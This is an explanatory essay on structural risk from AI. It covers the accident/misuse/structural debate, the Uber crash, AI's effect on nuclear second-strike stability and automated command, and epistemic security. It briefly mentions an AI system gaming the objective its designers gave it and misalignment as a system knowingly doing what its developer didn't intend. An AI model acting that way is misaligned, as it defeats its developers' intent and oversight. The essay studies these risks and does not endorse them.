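# Structural risk from AI and the turn to regulating individual models

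## What is structural risk, and how does it differ from accident and misuse?

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from examples. Its developers feed it large amounts of text, images or other data and adjust its internal numbers until its outputs are good enough. The amount of arithmetic this takes is called training compute and is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Developers and regulators track it partly because models trained with more compute have usually been more capable. AI governance research studies how laws, companies, governments and international bodies shape what people build with AI and how they use it, and how those institutions could do better.

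By 2019, researchers commonly sorted the risks of AI into accidents and misuse. In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), an essay for *Lawfare*, Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe argued that this division leaves out a good deal. They claimed that AI can do harm even when nothing malfunctions and nobody obviously misuses it, because it changes people's incentives and the environment in which they make decisions. They called their way of looking for such harm a structural perspective on risk.

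### The last step in the chain

Accident risk is the risk of harm from an AI system behaving in ways its makers or users did not intend. The standard example is a self-driving car that crashes because it misreads the road. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) defined accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from poor design" and broke the problem into five research questions, such as how to keep a system from gaming the objective its designers gave it. Misuse risk is the risk of harm from people using AI unethically, most clearly with malicious intent. Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention faked video used for political disruption and drones used as mobile bombs.

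They think both ideas are useful, but that people who have only these two look only at the last step in a causal chain. Someone who asks about misuse looks at the person who did the bad thing, and someone who asks about accidents looks at the system that failed. The remedies that come to mind therefore also target the last step: ethics guidelines for engineers and users, limits on obviously dangerous technology, and punishment for culprits. If the chain is longer, policymakers could intervene earlier, but they are mostly not looking at those earlier steps.

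Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate this with the outbreak of the First World War. European armies in 1914 mobilised by rail on interlocking timetables, so a government that mobilised had to do so quickly and completely. On one prominent interpretation, this helped cause and widen a war that came largely from defensive decisions and uncertainty. The trains ran as intended, and using them to move troops was not misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, so the case illustrates the mechanism but doesn't prove much about how often it operates.

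The word "structural" comes from social science, where "structure" means the conditions under which people act and "agency" means what they choose to do. Accident and misuse both concern agency. Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate the structural view with an avalanche, where they suggest it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than which event set it off.

### AI's effect on structure, and structure's effect on AI

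The structural perspective raises two questions. How does AI change the incentives and environments in which people make decisions? And how do existing incentives and environments affect people's decisions about AI?

Their most developed example of AI's effect on structure is nuclear. AI that makes hidden missiles easier to find could push frightened governments towards striking early, even if no AI system takes part in the war. In their shorter, more everyday examples, AI could push markets towards monopoly by giving big companies increasing returns to scale, lead employers to replace workers by making machines an attractive substitute, and erode privacy by making personal data easier to collect and sell. All of this could happen with every system working properly and nobody misusing AI.

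Later the same year, Schim van der Loeff, Bassi and colleagues (2019), in *AI Ethics for Systemic Issues*, worked through a case in more detail. An AI system predicts that in five years maize yields will fall by 20% in a region that grows a tenth of the world's maize, a loss of about 2% of world output. Growers hoard their stocks, prices jump, and the people who already struggle to buy food (about 820 million, by the paper's figure) suffer most. In another version, a militarily strong country learns that its farmland is degrading faster than its weaker neighbour's, which gives it a reason to take the neighbour's land. This is a thought experiment, though exporting countries did ban maize exports during the 2008 food crisis. It is useful because better engineering would not prevent the harm, which comes from people acting on a correct forecast.

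Zwetsloot and Dafoe use a fatal crash to show how structure affects AI. On 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. Commentators first blamed the car's brittle vision system, which would make the crash a plain accident. But Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote that the car had detected Herzberg early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, and that engineers had switched the brake off because they feared an oversensitive car would look bad beside competitors' cars. The engineers also felt they had to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. So career pressure inside the company and market pressure outside it both pushed towards the unsafe choice.

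The official account, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), came nine months later from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport crashes in the United States. The earlier account of the brakes was correct. The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking was off whenever Uber's software was driving, according to *“Inadequate safety culture” contributed to fatal Uber automated test vehicle crash* (2019), a summary from the European road-safety body ETSC. But the software had also failed. The sensors first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, as TTNews reported in *NTSB Slams Uber Self-Driving Car Unit's Safety Culture*, but the system's classification of her then kept changing. It did not recognise her as a jaywalking pedestrian, according to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did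 Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019).

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator in the car, who was looking at her phone. The contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators, and inadequate measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that mostly works. The NTSB traced all of these to the company's safety culture. It also faulted the state transport department's oversight, and Herzberg for crossing while impaired and away from the crosswalk. The NTSB's chairman called the collision "the last link of a long chain" in a statement quoted in Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019).

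The investigation supports the method of tracing causes back past the last step more than it supports the particular story. Investigators who did this found things worth fixing, but their list of causes covers only one company and one state agency. It includes neither the new chief executive nor Uber's competitors. Career and market pressures are what make the case structural, and the evidence for them here is Zwetsloot and Dafoe's account.

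### Would one better-behaved agent have helped?

Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish structural risk from accidents and misuse by asking whether the risk would have been much lower if one agent had behaved better. They expect that it would for accidents and misuse, whereas the structural perspective starts from the assumption that in many situations it would not.

When a fraudster misuses a voice generator to trick people out of their passwords, cutting off his access or changing his mind would prevent those thefts. When a car might misread the road and cause an accident, a more patient or more competent engineer would lower the chance of a crash. The erosion of privacy is a structural risk, and one company's decision not to collect its customers' data hardly changes the risk across society. The data are still as cheap to collect and as profitable to sell as before, so the company's rivals carry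 on.

The Uber crash is harder to classify. If Uber had replaced the engineer who turned off the brake, the new one would have answered to the same chief executive. If the whole company counts as the agent, then going by the NTSB's findings, a better safety culture would have cut the risk a lot, which makes the crash look like an ordinary accident caused by a careless firm. But if the risk is crashes by every firm hurrying to get self-driving cars on the road, reforming one firm matters much less. The classification therefore depends on how large an agent can be and which risk is being considered, and the 2019 essay settles neither. Misuse raises the same problem. Stopping one fraudster prevents his thefts, but if voice generators are cheap, there will be others, and total fraud may barely change.

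Google DeepMind later turned the test into a definition. Its 2025 paper on making artificial general intelligence safe, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, has four risk areas: misuse, misalignment (the system does something it knows its developer didn't intend), mistakes (the system causes harm without realising it) and structural risks. The paper defines structural risks as harms from interactions among several people, organisations or AI systems, where changing any one person's behaviour, or fixing any one system's alignment or safety controls, would not have been enough to prevent the harm. Under that definition, the Uber crash, the main example from 2019, is probably not a structural risk, because an operator with her eyes on the road might well have prevented it. That is so even if the 2019 account of career and market pressure is right.

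### What the 2019 essay asked for

If incentives are a large part of the problem, more careful engineering can't fully solve it. Within a country, legislatures, agencies and courts can impose rules and liability on all competitors together, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe think the biggest obstacle to this is regulators' lack of resources and competence. No such authority exists between countries. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, who knew that autonomous weapons carry serious accident risk but could still see the United States building them if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed".

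As a modest first step, Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted social scientists and historians to join the discussion. People worried about misuse were consulting experts on other dual-use technologies such as biotechnology, and people worried about accidents were consulting machine-learning engineers. Experts on how wars, segregation and climate change can come about without anyone wanting them were mostly absent. Zwetsloot and Dafoe put part of the blame on social scientists, who outside economics had been slow to take an interest.

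They also wanted people to start work on collective norms and institutions, because a company or country acting alone can't remove a pressure that its competitors create. They say an agreement needs a shared definition of the problem, consensus on where to draw the lines, the technical means to monitor compliance and the political means to punish violations, and that it may fail even then. They cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals as precedents. Both make the case look a little stronger than it is, because an incentive to hurry is much harder to inspect than missile launchers or tonnes of chemicals.

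### A lens or a category?

"Structural risk" soon became the name of a third category of risk, alongside accident and misuse. Schim van der Loeff and colleagues already wrote about risks that stem from neither accidents nor malicious use, and a legal paper, *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), lists accident, misuse and structural risks, with a footnote to the 2019 essay. Some texts use the term for both a kind of risk and a perspective. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) uses "a structural AI risk" in its subtitle for one particular mechanism, then describes the purpose of "taking a structural risk perspective".

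In 2022, Sam Clarke, a researcher at the Center for the Governance of AI, and Jess Whittlestone objected to treating structural risk as a separate category. They wrote *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* because they had noticed people using the term for different things and had been confused themselves about where the category ended. Most of their points come from a talk by Zwetsloot. They say structure is first of all a perspective, or "lens", for asking how incentives make people, including competent and well-meaning people, more likely to do something harmful. That question applies to any risk, including accidents and misuse.

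If every risk has structural causes to some degree, it makes no sense to ask, for example, what proportion of existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or something comparably final) is structural. Clarke and Whittlestone suggest asking instead how important structural causes are for a given risk, or how much a change in incentives would reduce it compared with other interventions.

Clarke and Whittlestone still think two kinds of example are worth separating, and these match the two questions of 2019. The first is AI risks with structural causes, such as Uber's trade-off between safety and performance, or researchers publishing a model for the sake of their reputation and so making it available to people who misuse it. The second is "non-AI" risks that AI partly causes, such as monopoly or nuclear war, where the final harm need not involve an AI system. Both kinds overlap with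 accident and misuse. In a footnote, they add that people are free to define a category of risks in which structural causes are especially important, provided they say so and accept that its boundaries will be vague.

That footnote still lets us define a structural risk as one due mainly to incentives and environment, so that changing one actor's behaviour would barely reduce it. "Mainly" and "barely" are judgement calls, so two careful people may classify the same case differently, and any percentage based on such classifications depends as much on who made them as on AI. Comparisons of interventions hold up better. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) makes one for future AI systems more capable than humans. It argues that many techniques for making an AI do what its operators want also make it easier for bad operators to misuse, so technical work on one danger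 can increase the other. Slowing a race between developers, however, should plausibly reduce both. Thinking in terms of accident or misuse would not lead anyone to that option, but thinking about structural causes does so quite directly.

One of the two later doubted the whole framework, telling a critical reader in the comments under the post that the concept "mostly just introduces unnecessary/confusing abstraction". On this view, when things go wrong, the cause can be malice, incompetence or incentives, usually in some mixture, and people should simply remember all of them. Sorting risks by whichever cause is "mostly" responsible doesn't help, because nobody knows what "mostly" means. This is a fair point about vocabulary, and it keeps incentives on the list, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted. But the plain checklist prompts people to ask why somebody made a bad choice, and is less likely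 to prompt them to ask whether AI has changed the choices of people who never touch it, such as a general who wonders if his missiles are still hidden.

### What "accident" hides

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, machine-learning researcher David Krueger (2023) criticizes how the two terms assign blame. He expects companies to deploy AI recklessly unless regulation stops them, as he would with any technology whose harms fall largely on other people. Calling a resulting disaster an "accident" would excuse developers who should have known better, some of whom almost certainly did. "Misuse" suggests a supervillain, but Krueger thinks almost nobody wants to destroy the world, while most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk to everyone in exchange for a large personal benefit. Neither category covers that behaviour.

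Several readers didn't hear the word "accident" that way. John Wentworth said he associates it with painfully obvious risks that nobody mitigated, as in industry. Steven Byrnes pointed to Three Mile Island, where the official commission had "accident" in its title and assigned plenty of blame. Rohin Shah thought "structural" was the word that excuses people. He wrote that the Boeing 737 MAX crashes are "accidents" and the public blames Boeing, whereas "structural" sounds as if no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Krueger called this a good point and conceded a rhetorical case against the structural framing. He still worried that talk of accidents makes people think developers only need to be more careful, when the incentives will keep pushing them to be less careful.

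The disagreement had narrowed a lot by the end. Krueger added a note saying he mainly objected to the dichotomy, not to either word, and Byrnes agreed that the dichotomy is bad for catastrophic risk. He gave the example of a war in which both sides use powerful AI systems and the crossfire wipes out humanity. The systems do what their generals wanted, and neither side need be a "bad actor". "Accident" and "misuse" are still adequate descriptions of the last step before the harm, as long as nobody takes them for a complete list. Describing a cause also doesn't settle who is to blame. The NTSB, for example, named a distracted driver and a bad safety culture in the same finding.

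Krueger says that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, "like climate change". But Clarke and Whittlestone's post, which he recommends as a primer, explains why such a proportion is meaningless. Read charitably, his claim is that structural causes matter a great deal in most of the ways things could go badly, which people can debate one scenario at a time.

There is also disagreement about how much fault is involved. Krueger thinks negligence is the normal case. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) argues that organisations can complete every safety process they have and still drift towards failure "not through negligence or malice", but through the same kind of internal dynamics that preceded earlier technological disasters. The two views suggest different remedies, because liability works on people who knew better but does much less about people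 who sincerely believed their process was working.

### Kilian's attempt at a classification

Kyle Kilian of the Transformative Futures Institute, by contrast, tried to develop the category properly. *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian 2024, revised May 2025) takes Clarke's two groups and adds a third. "Antecedent structural causes" are social conditions that make an AI hazard more likely, such as a race that leads a company to release a system before testing it, or a norm of publishing everything openly. "Antecedent AI system causes" are cases where the technology changes society, such as social media algorithms that shift political opinion. In "deleterious feedback loops", society and the technology affect each other. For example, rivalry between the United States and China leads to American export controls on chips, the controls speed up China's own chip industry, and the rivalry gets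 worse.

He puts three drivers under these (trust, power and incentives) and follows each from the individual to the global level. He also sketches a structural risk index, like the indices that governments and investors use for political risk. It would track the spread of AI, its integration into business and defence, the state of AI policy, and how much people and organisations depend on AI. An analyst would put each measure on a common scale, say 1 to 10, combine them, and feed the results into simulations in which companies and states react to each other.

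Kilian's classification doesn't really hold together, and he partly admits it. He calls the sorting "somewhat of a chicken-and-egg problem", writes that all structural risks involve feedback loops (so his added group is a matter of emphasis), and grants that structural risks "can be framed more clearly as a perspective". He also draws the boundaries very widely. He gives the use of an AI system to design a bioweapon as an example of an antecedent AI system cause, although it is a clear case of misuse.

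The index is more promising because it doesn't need the category. Kilian says it would measure the forces behind risks and not any specific risk, which is compatible with Clarke and Whittlestone's lens. But it is hard to decide which direction counts as bad. The index treats the wide spread of powerful models as a source of risk because careless or hostile actors get them too. Kilian also reports an argument by Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, that restricting models concentrates power in a few hands, and power is one of Kilian's three drivers. An increase in open release would therefore raise the score for someone worried about careless states and lower it for someone worried about monopolies, and an analyst couldn't determine from a score between 1 and 10 which of them is right.

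## How could AI raise the risk of nuclear war without failing or being misused?

Researchers have worked out the structural argument in most detail for nuclear war. Zwetsloot and Dafoe used nuclear war as their clearest example in 2019, but the detailed work came from specialists in nuclear strategy and arms control, who published a series of studies between 2017 and 2020. They mainly asked whether countries could still hide their missiles and submarines once computers got better at looking for them.

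### Hiding the second strike

A nuclear-armed state deters attack with a second-strike capability, meaning that enough of its weapons would survive an enemy's first strike to do unacceptable damage in return. When two rivals both have this capability, neither gains by attacking first. The Belfer Center policy brief *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017), by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, describes how states protect it by putting missiles in reinforced silos, hiding them on submarines and trucks, and keeping enough of them that some should survive.

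AI mainly affects how well a country can hide its nuclear weapons. To find a road-mobile launcher, an attacker has to combine satellite images, radar and intercepted signals before the launcher moves, and machine learning could speed up that analysis.

Suppose AI makes country A better at destroying country B's nuclear weapons. B's leaders can't inspect A's software, so they don't know how much better, and they have to consider that A could destroy most of their weapons in a crisis. They can respond by raising the alert level, letting field commanders decide to launch, or planning to launch at the first warning of an attack. Each response makes sense for a government that only wants to avoid being disarmed, but it also makes B readier to fire, which gives A's leaders a reason to strike first. The risk of war rises even though nothing has malfunctioned and neither government wants a war.

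Geist and Lohn (2018), in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, explain why B has no easy solution. They distinguish first-strike stability, where no state can launch a surprise attack without fearing devastating retaliation, from crisis stability, where leaders can get through a confrontation like the Cuban missile crisis without escalating. The threat of large, automatic retaliation is the best protection against a surprise attack, but it is extremely dangerous in a crisis, when both sides are moving forces around to send signals.

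### An illustrative calculation

In a hypothetical example, country B keeps four submarines at sea, and country A has a probability p of locating each one, independently of the others. The chance that A finds all four is p⁴. At p = 0.5 this is 6%, and B can feel fairly safe. At p = 0.9 it is 66%. A's chance of finding any one submarine has less than doubled, but its chance of finding all four has risen more than tenfold.

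The chances of finding each submarine may not be independent. If A uses the same sensors and software against every submarine, one breakthrough could expose all of them, and one good jamming technique could protect all of them. Or A might have too few sensors, so that following one submarine means losing another. The table shows how much this dependence changes the result while p stays the same.

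| Chance of finding each submarine | All four found, if independent | All four found, if searches succeed or fail together | Lowest possible chance of finding all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6% | 50% | 0% |
| 0.7 | 24% | 70% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 66% | 90% | 60% |

The example also leaves out time. A has to know where all four are at the same moment and sink them nearly together, because an attack on one warns the rest. The example also assumes that p is known. B's leaders would be guessing at it, probably pessimistically, and a modest error in p makes a big difference to whether they think they are safe.

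### Vulnerable forces

Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argued that technology is already undermining states' ability to protect their arsenals from counterforce attacks, which target an enemy's nuclear weapons rather than its cities. They used geospatial analysis and unclassified models. By their estimates, a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance in 2017. At those rates, one warhead aimed at each of 200 silos would have left about 182 standing in 1985 and about 20 in 2017. Two warheads per silo would have left about two in 2017, if the misses are independent.

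This is a change in missile guidance and has little to do with AI. AI is relevant to concealment, where Lieber and Press have a trend but no comparable pair of numbers. American-led forces had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles in 1991, and since then the United States has acquired better radar satellites, drones, ground sensors and data processing. Lieber and Press think finding mobile forces is still hard but getting easier.

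Lieber and Press conclude that the United States should improve its counterforce weapons and avoid cutting its arsenal, since cuts leave an attacker with fewer targets. Someone worried mainly about crises could accept their analysis and want the opposite. They answer that restraint would achieve little, because modern conventional warfare depends on the same surveillance and precision weapons, so the United States will keep improving them whether or not it wants to threaten anyone's nuclear forces. In Geist and Lohn's example, Washington wants to be able to track a minor nuclear power's mobile launchers, and Russia and China fear that the technology will mature into a threat to theirs. American restraint might lower the risk a good deal, so this isn't purely a risk that no single actor can change. But the reasons against restraint are ordinary military ones, and they don't require anyone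 to want a nuclear war.

Geist and Lohn drew on three workshops that RAND held in May and June 2017 to consider the period up to 2040. The workshops had 16, 19 and 15 participants from nuclear security, AI research, government and industry. Participants seemed to agree that advanced AI could severely damage strategic stability, but they disagreed about how and why. At the second workshop, a group of mostly nuclear specialists concluded that AI could track an enemy's retaliatory forces. Another group, which included a prominent expert on generative adversarial networks (systems that learn to produce convincing fakes), thought states would be able to fool any such tracker. Geist and Lohn add that the AI researchers who attended were probably more interested in safety than most of their colleagues, so people who expect AI to have little effect may have been underrepresented.

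The most concrete part of the study is a RAND model of an attack on a mobile launcher. Even if the attacker knows exactly where the launcher is, the launcher can move while the missile is in flight. Covering one launcher would take three 475-kiloton warheads from submarine-launched missiles with a ten-minute flight time, or five 100-kiloton ones. Accurate cruise missiles fired from nearby would need only one or two nuclear warheads, and conventional weapons fired from a few minutes away might be enough. An attacker therefore has to move forces close to the launchers, where the other side can see them gathering and may decide to use its missiles before it loses them. The attacker is also under pressure to act quickly, since each opportunity lasts only minutes.

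This suggests that states could address the problem without restricting AI, by agreeing not to base such weapons within a certain distance of each other's mobile launchers and verifying compliance. Several workshop participants similarly thought that sensors would be easier to monitor than the software that processes their data.

### Automated warning and command

Insecure states may also automate more of their nuclear warning and command systems, which is the central prediction of *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019). A state that fears losing its leaders and communications in the first minutes of a war may accept the risk of a computer error, while a state confident in its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack has little reason to.

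The main precedent comes from the Soviet Union. Late in the Cold War, it reportedly considered a system, nicknamed "Dead Hand", that would automatically launch the country's surviving missiles if the system could not reach the political leadership. According to Geist and Lohn, the Soviets seem to have chosen a version called Perimetr, which passed launch authority to field commanders and always required a human.

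Keeping a human in the chain helps only if that person is willing to doubt the machine. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missile launches with the "highest" confidence. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, put the odds of a real attack at about even and correctly reported a malfunction. In 2003 the crews of American Patriot air-defence batteries also had the final say, but they trusted their automated radar systems and shot down two friendly aircraft. Horowitz and colleagues call this excessive trust automation bias. Because of it, people can follow a rule requiring human approval without exercising much judgement.

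A war that began this way would be triggered by an accident, but its structural cause would be the earlier choice to automate out of fear of the rival's capabilities. Automation might also reduce the risk. Geist and Lohn think more reliable early warning could reduce false alarms, which would make it less dangerous to keep missiles ready to launch. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), which covers both sides of this debate, quotes a 2019 proposal by Lowther and McGiffin that the United States may need an automated strategic response system based on AI. It also gives the main technical objection, that there is very little real data on nuclear war from which such a system could learn.

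### Faster escalation

AI in purely conventional forces could have a similar effect by speeding up combat. An autonomous aircraft that reacts faster than a pilot has an advantage, so each side wants one. When both have them, the fighting may move faster than commanders can follow. Horowitz and colleagues argue that leaders who fear losing before they understand the situation have a reason to escalate early, possibly to nuclear weapons. They add in a note that a type of automation can be useful to one side but harmful when both adopt it, which describes structural risk well.

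Another concern besides speed is the balance of conventional forces. If autonomous forces gave one country a decisive conventional advantage, a weaker nuclear-armed opponent might rely more on its nuclear weapons. Russian strategists wrote in 2009 that robotic systems could one day match the battlefield effect of nuclear weapons. But Horowitz and colleagues also see ways AI could lower the risk. AI comes largely from the commercial sector and spreads quickly, so it could help weaker states catch up. Better processing of sensor data could also give leaders more time and reassure them that no surprise attack is coming. They leave open whether the net effect on nuclear stability is good or bad.

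### How much should anyone worry?

Horowitz and colleagues also make the fullest case against the idea that AI will expose hidden arsenals. They argue that Lieber and Press assume the attacker's sensors are intact and the enemy isn't interfering with them. That fits a surprise attack in peacetime better than an escalating conventional war, where both sides would already be attacking satellites and using decoys. Finding most of the launchers also isn't enough. One surviving warhead could destroy a city, so even a small chance of missing one may deter an attack.

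Submarines are harder still, because the hunter has to detect a submarine, confirm what it is, keep track of it and bring a weapon within range, which can take hours or days. Small, cheap drones carry short-range sensors and soon run down their batteries. Gliders that draw energy from differences in ocean temperature last much longer but are too slow to follow a submarine. Underwater communication is short-range and slow, so the drones would depend on relays at the surface or in the air, which the enemy can jam. Watching narrow straits would need fewer sensors, but only Chinese and British submarines have to pass through them to reach their main targets, and China also has land-based missiles that can reach the whole United States. Better software since 2019 may have weakened some of these objections, such as the doubt that anyone could coordinate so many drones reliably, but it does much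 less to overcome the limits of batteries and the physics of seawater.

A further objection is that militaries are cautious. Horowitz and colleagues doubt that risk-averse bureaucracies will be among the first to use machine learning in nuclear operations. In *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2020), the final report of a two-year project at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues likewise expect adoption to be slow and steady. They find it hard to imagine AI alone setting off a nuclear war, and think political tension, poor communication and badly signalled intentions would matter at least as much.

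These points have decent replies. Lieber and Press note that for periods of the Cold War the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea, so it was possible to find submarines before modern AI. They expect powerful countries to keep their forces safe and weaker ones with small arsenals to struggle. Horowitz and colleagues expect those weaker countries to be the least cautious about automation.

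Nearly all these researchers, including Horowitz and colleagues, reply that leaders who believe their forces are vulnerable may raise alert levels or delegate launch authority even if the belief is wrong. Boulanin and colleagues think a rival's investment in AI could have this effect before the technology works, even if it isn't for nuclear use. The danger can therefore be real even if the sceptics are right about the engineering, but this makes the argument hard to refute, since a sensor network is then dangerous whether or not it works. The best test is whether frightened states change what they do. Russia has done so to some extent. Geist and Lohn connect its return to large silo-based missiles, which encourage a launch while an attack is still under way, with anxiety about American threats to its mobile ones. President Putin presented Russia's nuclear-armed underwater drone as an answer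 to American missile defences. Both cases support the claim that fear changes nuclear forces, though the fear was of American capabilities in general, and it isn't clear that AI added much.

### Human control, and where the research went

Governments have responded mainly to the danger of automated nuclear command. Five of the nine nuclear-armed states have said explicitly that they intend to keep human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to a paper by Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer for SIPRI (2025). Chernavskikh and Palayer cite a working paper that the United States, Britain and France submitted to the 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting between Xi Jinping and Joe Biden in Lima in November 2024, and a document from a September 2024 summit on military AI.

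These commitments are useful, but they don't address most of the structural problem. In the hidden-submarine scenario, a person orders the launch because he is afraid of losing his weapons. Keeping him in control doesn't make the submarines harder to find or slow the pace of the war.

Chernavskikh and Palayer focus on AI in non-nuclear systems, which the declarations leave out. They are concerned about software that may bias commanders towards acting by giving them opaque recommendations, and about autonomy in conventional weapons that could threaten nuclear forces. Conventional and nuclear forces also share equipment. American early-warning satellites are used to detect both kinds of attack, and Russia's Iskander launchers can fire both kinds of warhead. If a state used AI in a cyberattack on a satellite for conventional aims, the victim might respond as if its nuclear deterrent were under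 attack. Chernavskikh and Palayer say that such indirect effects remain relatively underexplored, and they leave open whether AI creates new nuclear risks or worsens old ones.

The research seems to have been part of arms control before 2020 and to have stayed there. According to its announcement, *Artificial intelligence, strategic stability and nuclear risk* (2019), SIPRI released its first regional volume ahead of a 2019 preparatory meeting for an NPT review conference. The measures Boulanin and colleagues proposed in 2020 also came from arms control: raising awareness, openness about national programmes, joint work on the problem, and agreed limits on AI in nuclear forces. The Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation, helped fund the SIPRI project, the paper by Horowitz and colleagues, and SIPRI's 2025 paper.

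AI governance researchers cited this work more than they produced it. In a 2020 essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Dafoe put nuclear instability first in his list of pathways to existential risk that people miss if they think only about superintelligent machines, and cited SIPRI for it. The literature has clearly continued, though a few publications can't show whether it has grown or shrunk. In the first half of 2025, SIPRI published two papers on AI and nuclear risk, and the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published a report on AI and nuclear rivalry among the United States, China and Russia.

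## What is epistemic security, and how did it turn into a test of persuasive models?

Dafoe's 2020 essay for the Future of Humanity Institute also includes epistemic security in its list of pathways to existential risk. Epistemic security is a society's ability to produce, spread and use reliable information when making decisions. Dafoe thought social media had arguably left political communities more polarised and without a foundation of agreed facts. He argued that democracies that deliberate badly would also be worse at shaping advanced AI.

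A much longer account, *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* (Seger, Avin and colleagues, 2020), came out in October of that year. It describes an epistemically secure society as one that reliably averts threats to the processes by which people produce, distribute, acquire and assess reliable information. The report came out of workshops that Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) held with the Alan Turing Institute and a British defence laboratory. Because the definition is about processes, a society can meet it even when plenty of false stories circulate. *Epistemic security*, a guide from the Global Forum for Media Development (GFMD), similarly distinguishes the quality of content from the stability of the system by which societies know things.

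### Threats without a culprit

Seger and colleagues name four threats:

- Adversaries and blunderers can interfere with public decisions more easily than in the past, by spreading falsehoods on purpose or by mistake.
- People have far more information than they can attend to, so publishers trade accuracy for whatever grabs attention.
- Insular communities form quickly and reject information that challenges their views.
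- Technologies that select or generate information make it harder to judge whether a source deserves trust.

Adversaries are a misuse problem, blunderers are close to an accident problem, and competition for attention is a structural problem. A news site that gives up exaggerated headlines loses readers to sites that keep them, and the public ends up about as badly informed as before. *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* rejects a "laundry list" of threats with a narrow fix for each, because the threats interact and a fix for one can make another worse.

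The workshops studied imagined crises because weaknesses in a society's information systems are hard to see in quiet times. The six scenarios were a global health crisis, a character assassination, a state fake news campaign, an economic collapse, a xenophobic ethnic cleansing, and "epistemic babble", in which the public can no longer tell truth from fiction. For the health crisis, CSER's *Tackling misinformation during crisis* describes a map with hostile actors in red, groups fighting the crisis in blue and the public in green. Participants traced how each group affected the others, then marked in yellow where somebody could intervene. In the real COVID-19 crisis, false claims about cures, face coverings and the origin of the virus lowered trust in health authorities, which slowed the public response. A slow response could in turn lower trust further.

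*Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security* (Seger, 2026) describes a newer scenario, a bank run, in more detail. The scenario comes from workshops that the British think tank Demos and a security centre at the Alan Turing Institute held with 30 experts in September 2025. Hostile states spread exaggerated but plausible stories about British banks over a long period. When small but real thefts from customers' accounts come to light, the stories present them as evidence of a cover-up, and official reassurances stop working. Panic spreads through social media, messaging apps and deepfakes (realistic fake video or audio) of trusted financial figures. Customers rush to move their money, which overloads the banks' digital systems, and one bank needs emergency support from the Treasury, which people take as proof of a collapse.

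This begins as misuse, but removing the trolls would leave the low trust, the fragile bank software and the real thefts in place for the next rumour. The customers are also behaving sensibly, because even a sound bank can run out of cash if enough people withdraw at once. Something similar happened on a small scale in 2019, when false rumours on WhatsApp led customers to withdraw money from Metro Bank, which was solvent. The rumours were believable partly because the bank's share price had fallen.

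Seger's 2022 article *Exploring epistemic security* describes a panic that nobody intended. In 2017, when the official terrorist threat level was "severe", two men shouted at each other on a London Underground platform. False reports of gunfire spread on Twitter, and Christmas shoppers stampeded through Oxford Circus. The case shows that information systems can fail even when no single message is to blame. It doesn't show that AI makes such failures more common, since the panic did not require AI.

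The article's best example of AI's own contribution is that once people know convincing fakes exist, a politician can dismiss a real recording as fake. Seger mentions claims that videos were faked, which helped to justify a coup in Gabon and to clear a Malaysian cabinet minister. Trust in video can fall this way even if hardly anyone believes an actual deepfake, and a developer would do little to restore it by making its own video generator safer.

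### What the 2020 report recommended

Seger and colleagues want governments and others to raise the cost of spreading falsehoods, for instance by fining information organisations that fail to do a minimum of fact-checking. They also suggest certifying responsible sources and boosting reliable information with methods that professionals already use, such as scientific replication and legal standards of evidence. They want governments to monitor information systems for hostile action during crises, and to practise mapping whole systems and planning hypothetical attacks on them. Finally, they recommend building relationships with expert advisers before a crisis and funding research groups that bring those experts together.

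The fines are the riskiest idea, because people might well see a fine on a critical newspaper as a cover-up, just as they see reassurance in the bank-run scenario. Seger and colleagues acknowledge that communities disagree about what makes information reliable and that interventions have unintended effects. They recommend no rules for individual AI models.

### Persuasion becomes a capability

From 2023, AI policy began to treat part of this subject as a question about models. The 2023 proposal for frontier regulation listed personalised disinformation as a dangerous capability, and the EU's code of practice later covered harmful manipulation. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which the company uses to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, tracked persuasion as a separate category and tested models for it. OpenAI removed that category in its 2025 revision and said it would instead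 handle the risk through rules on how customers may use its products and by investigating misuse.

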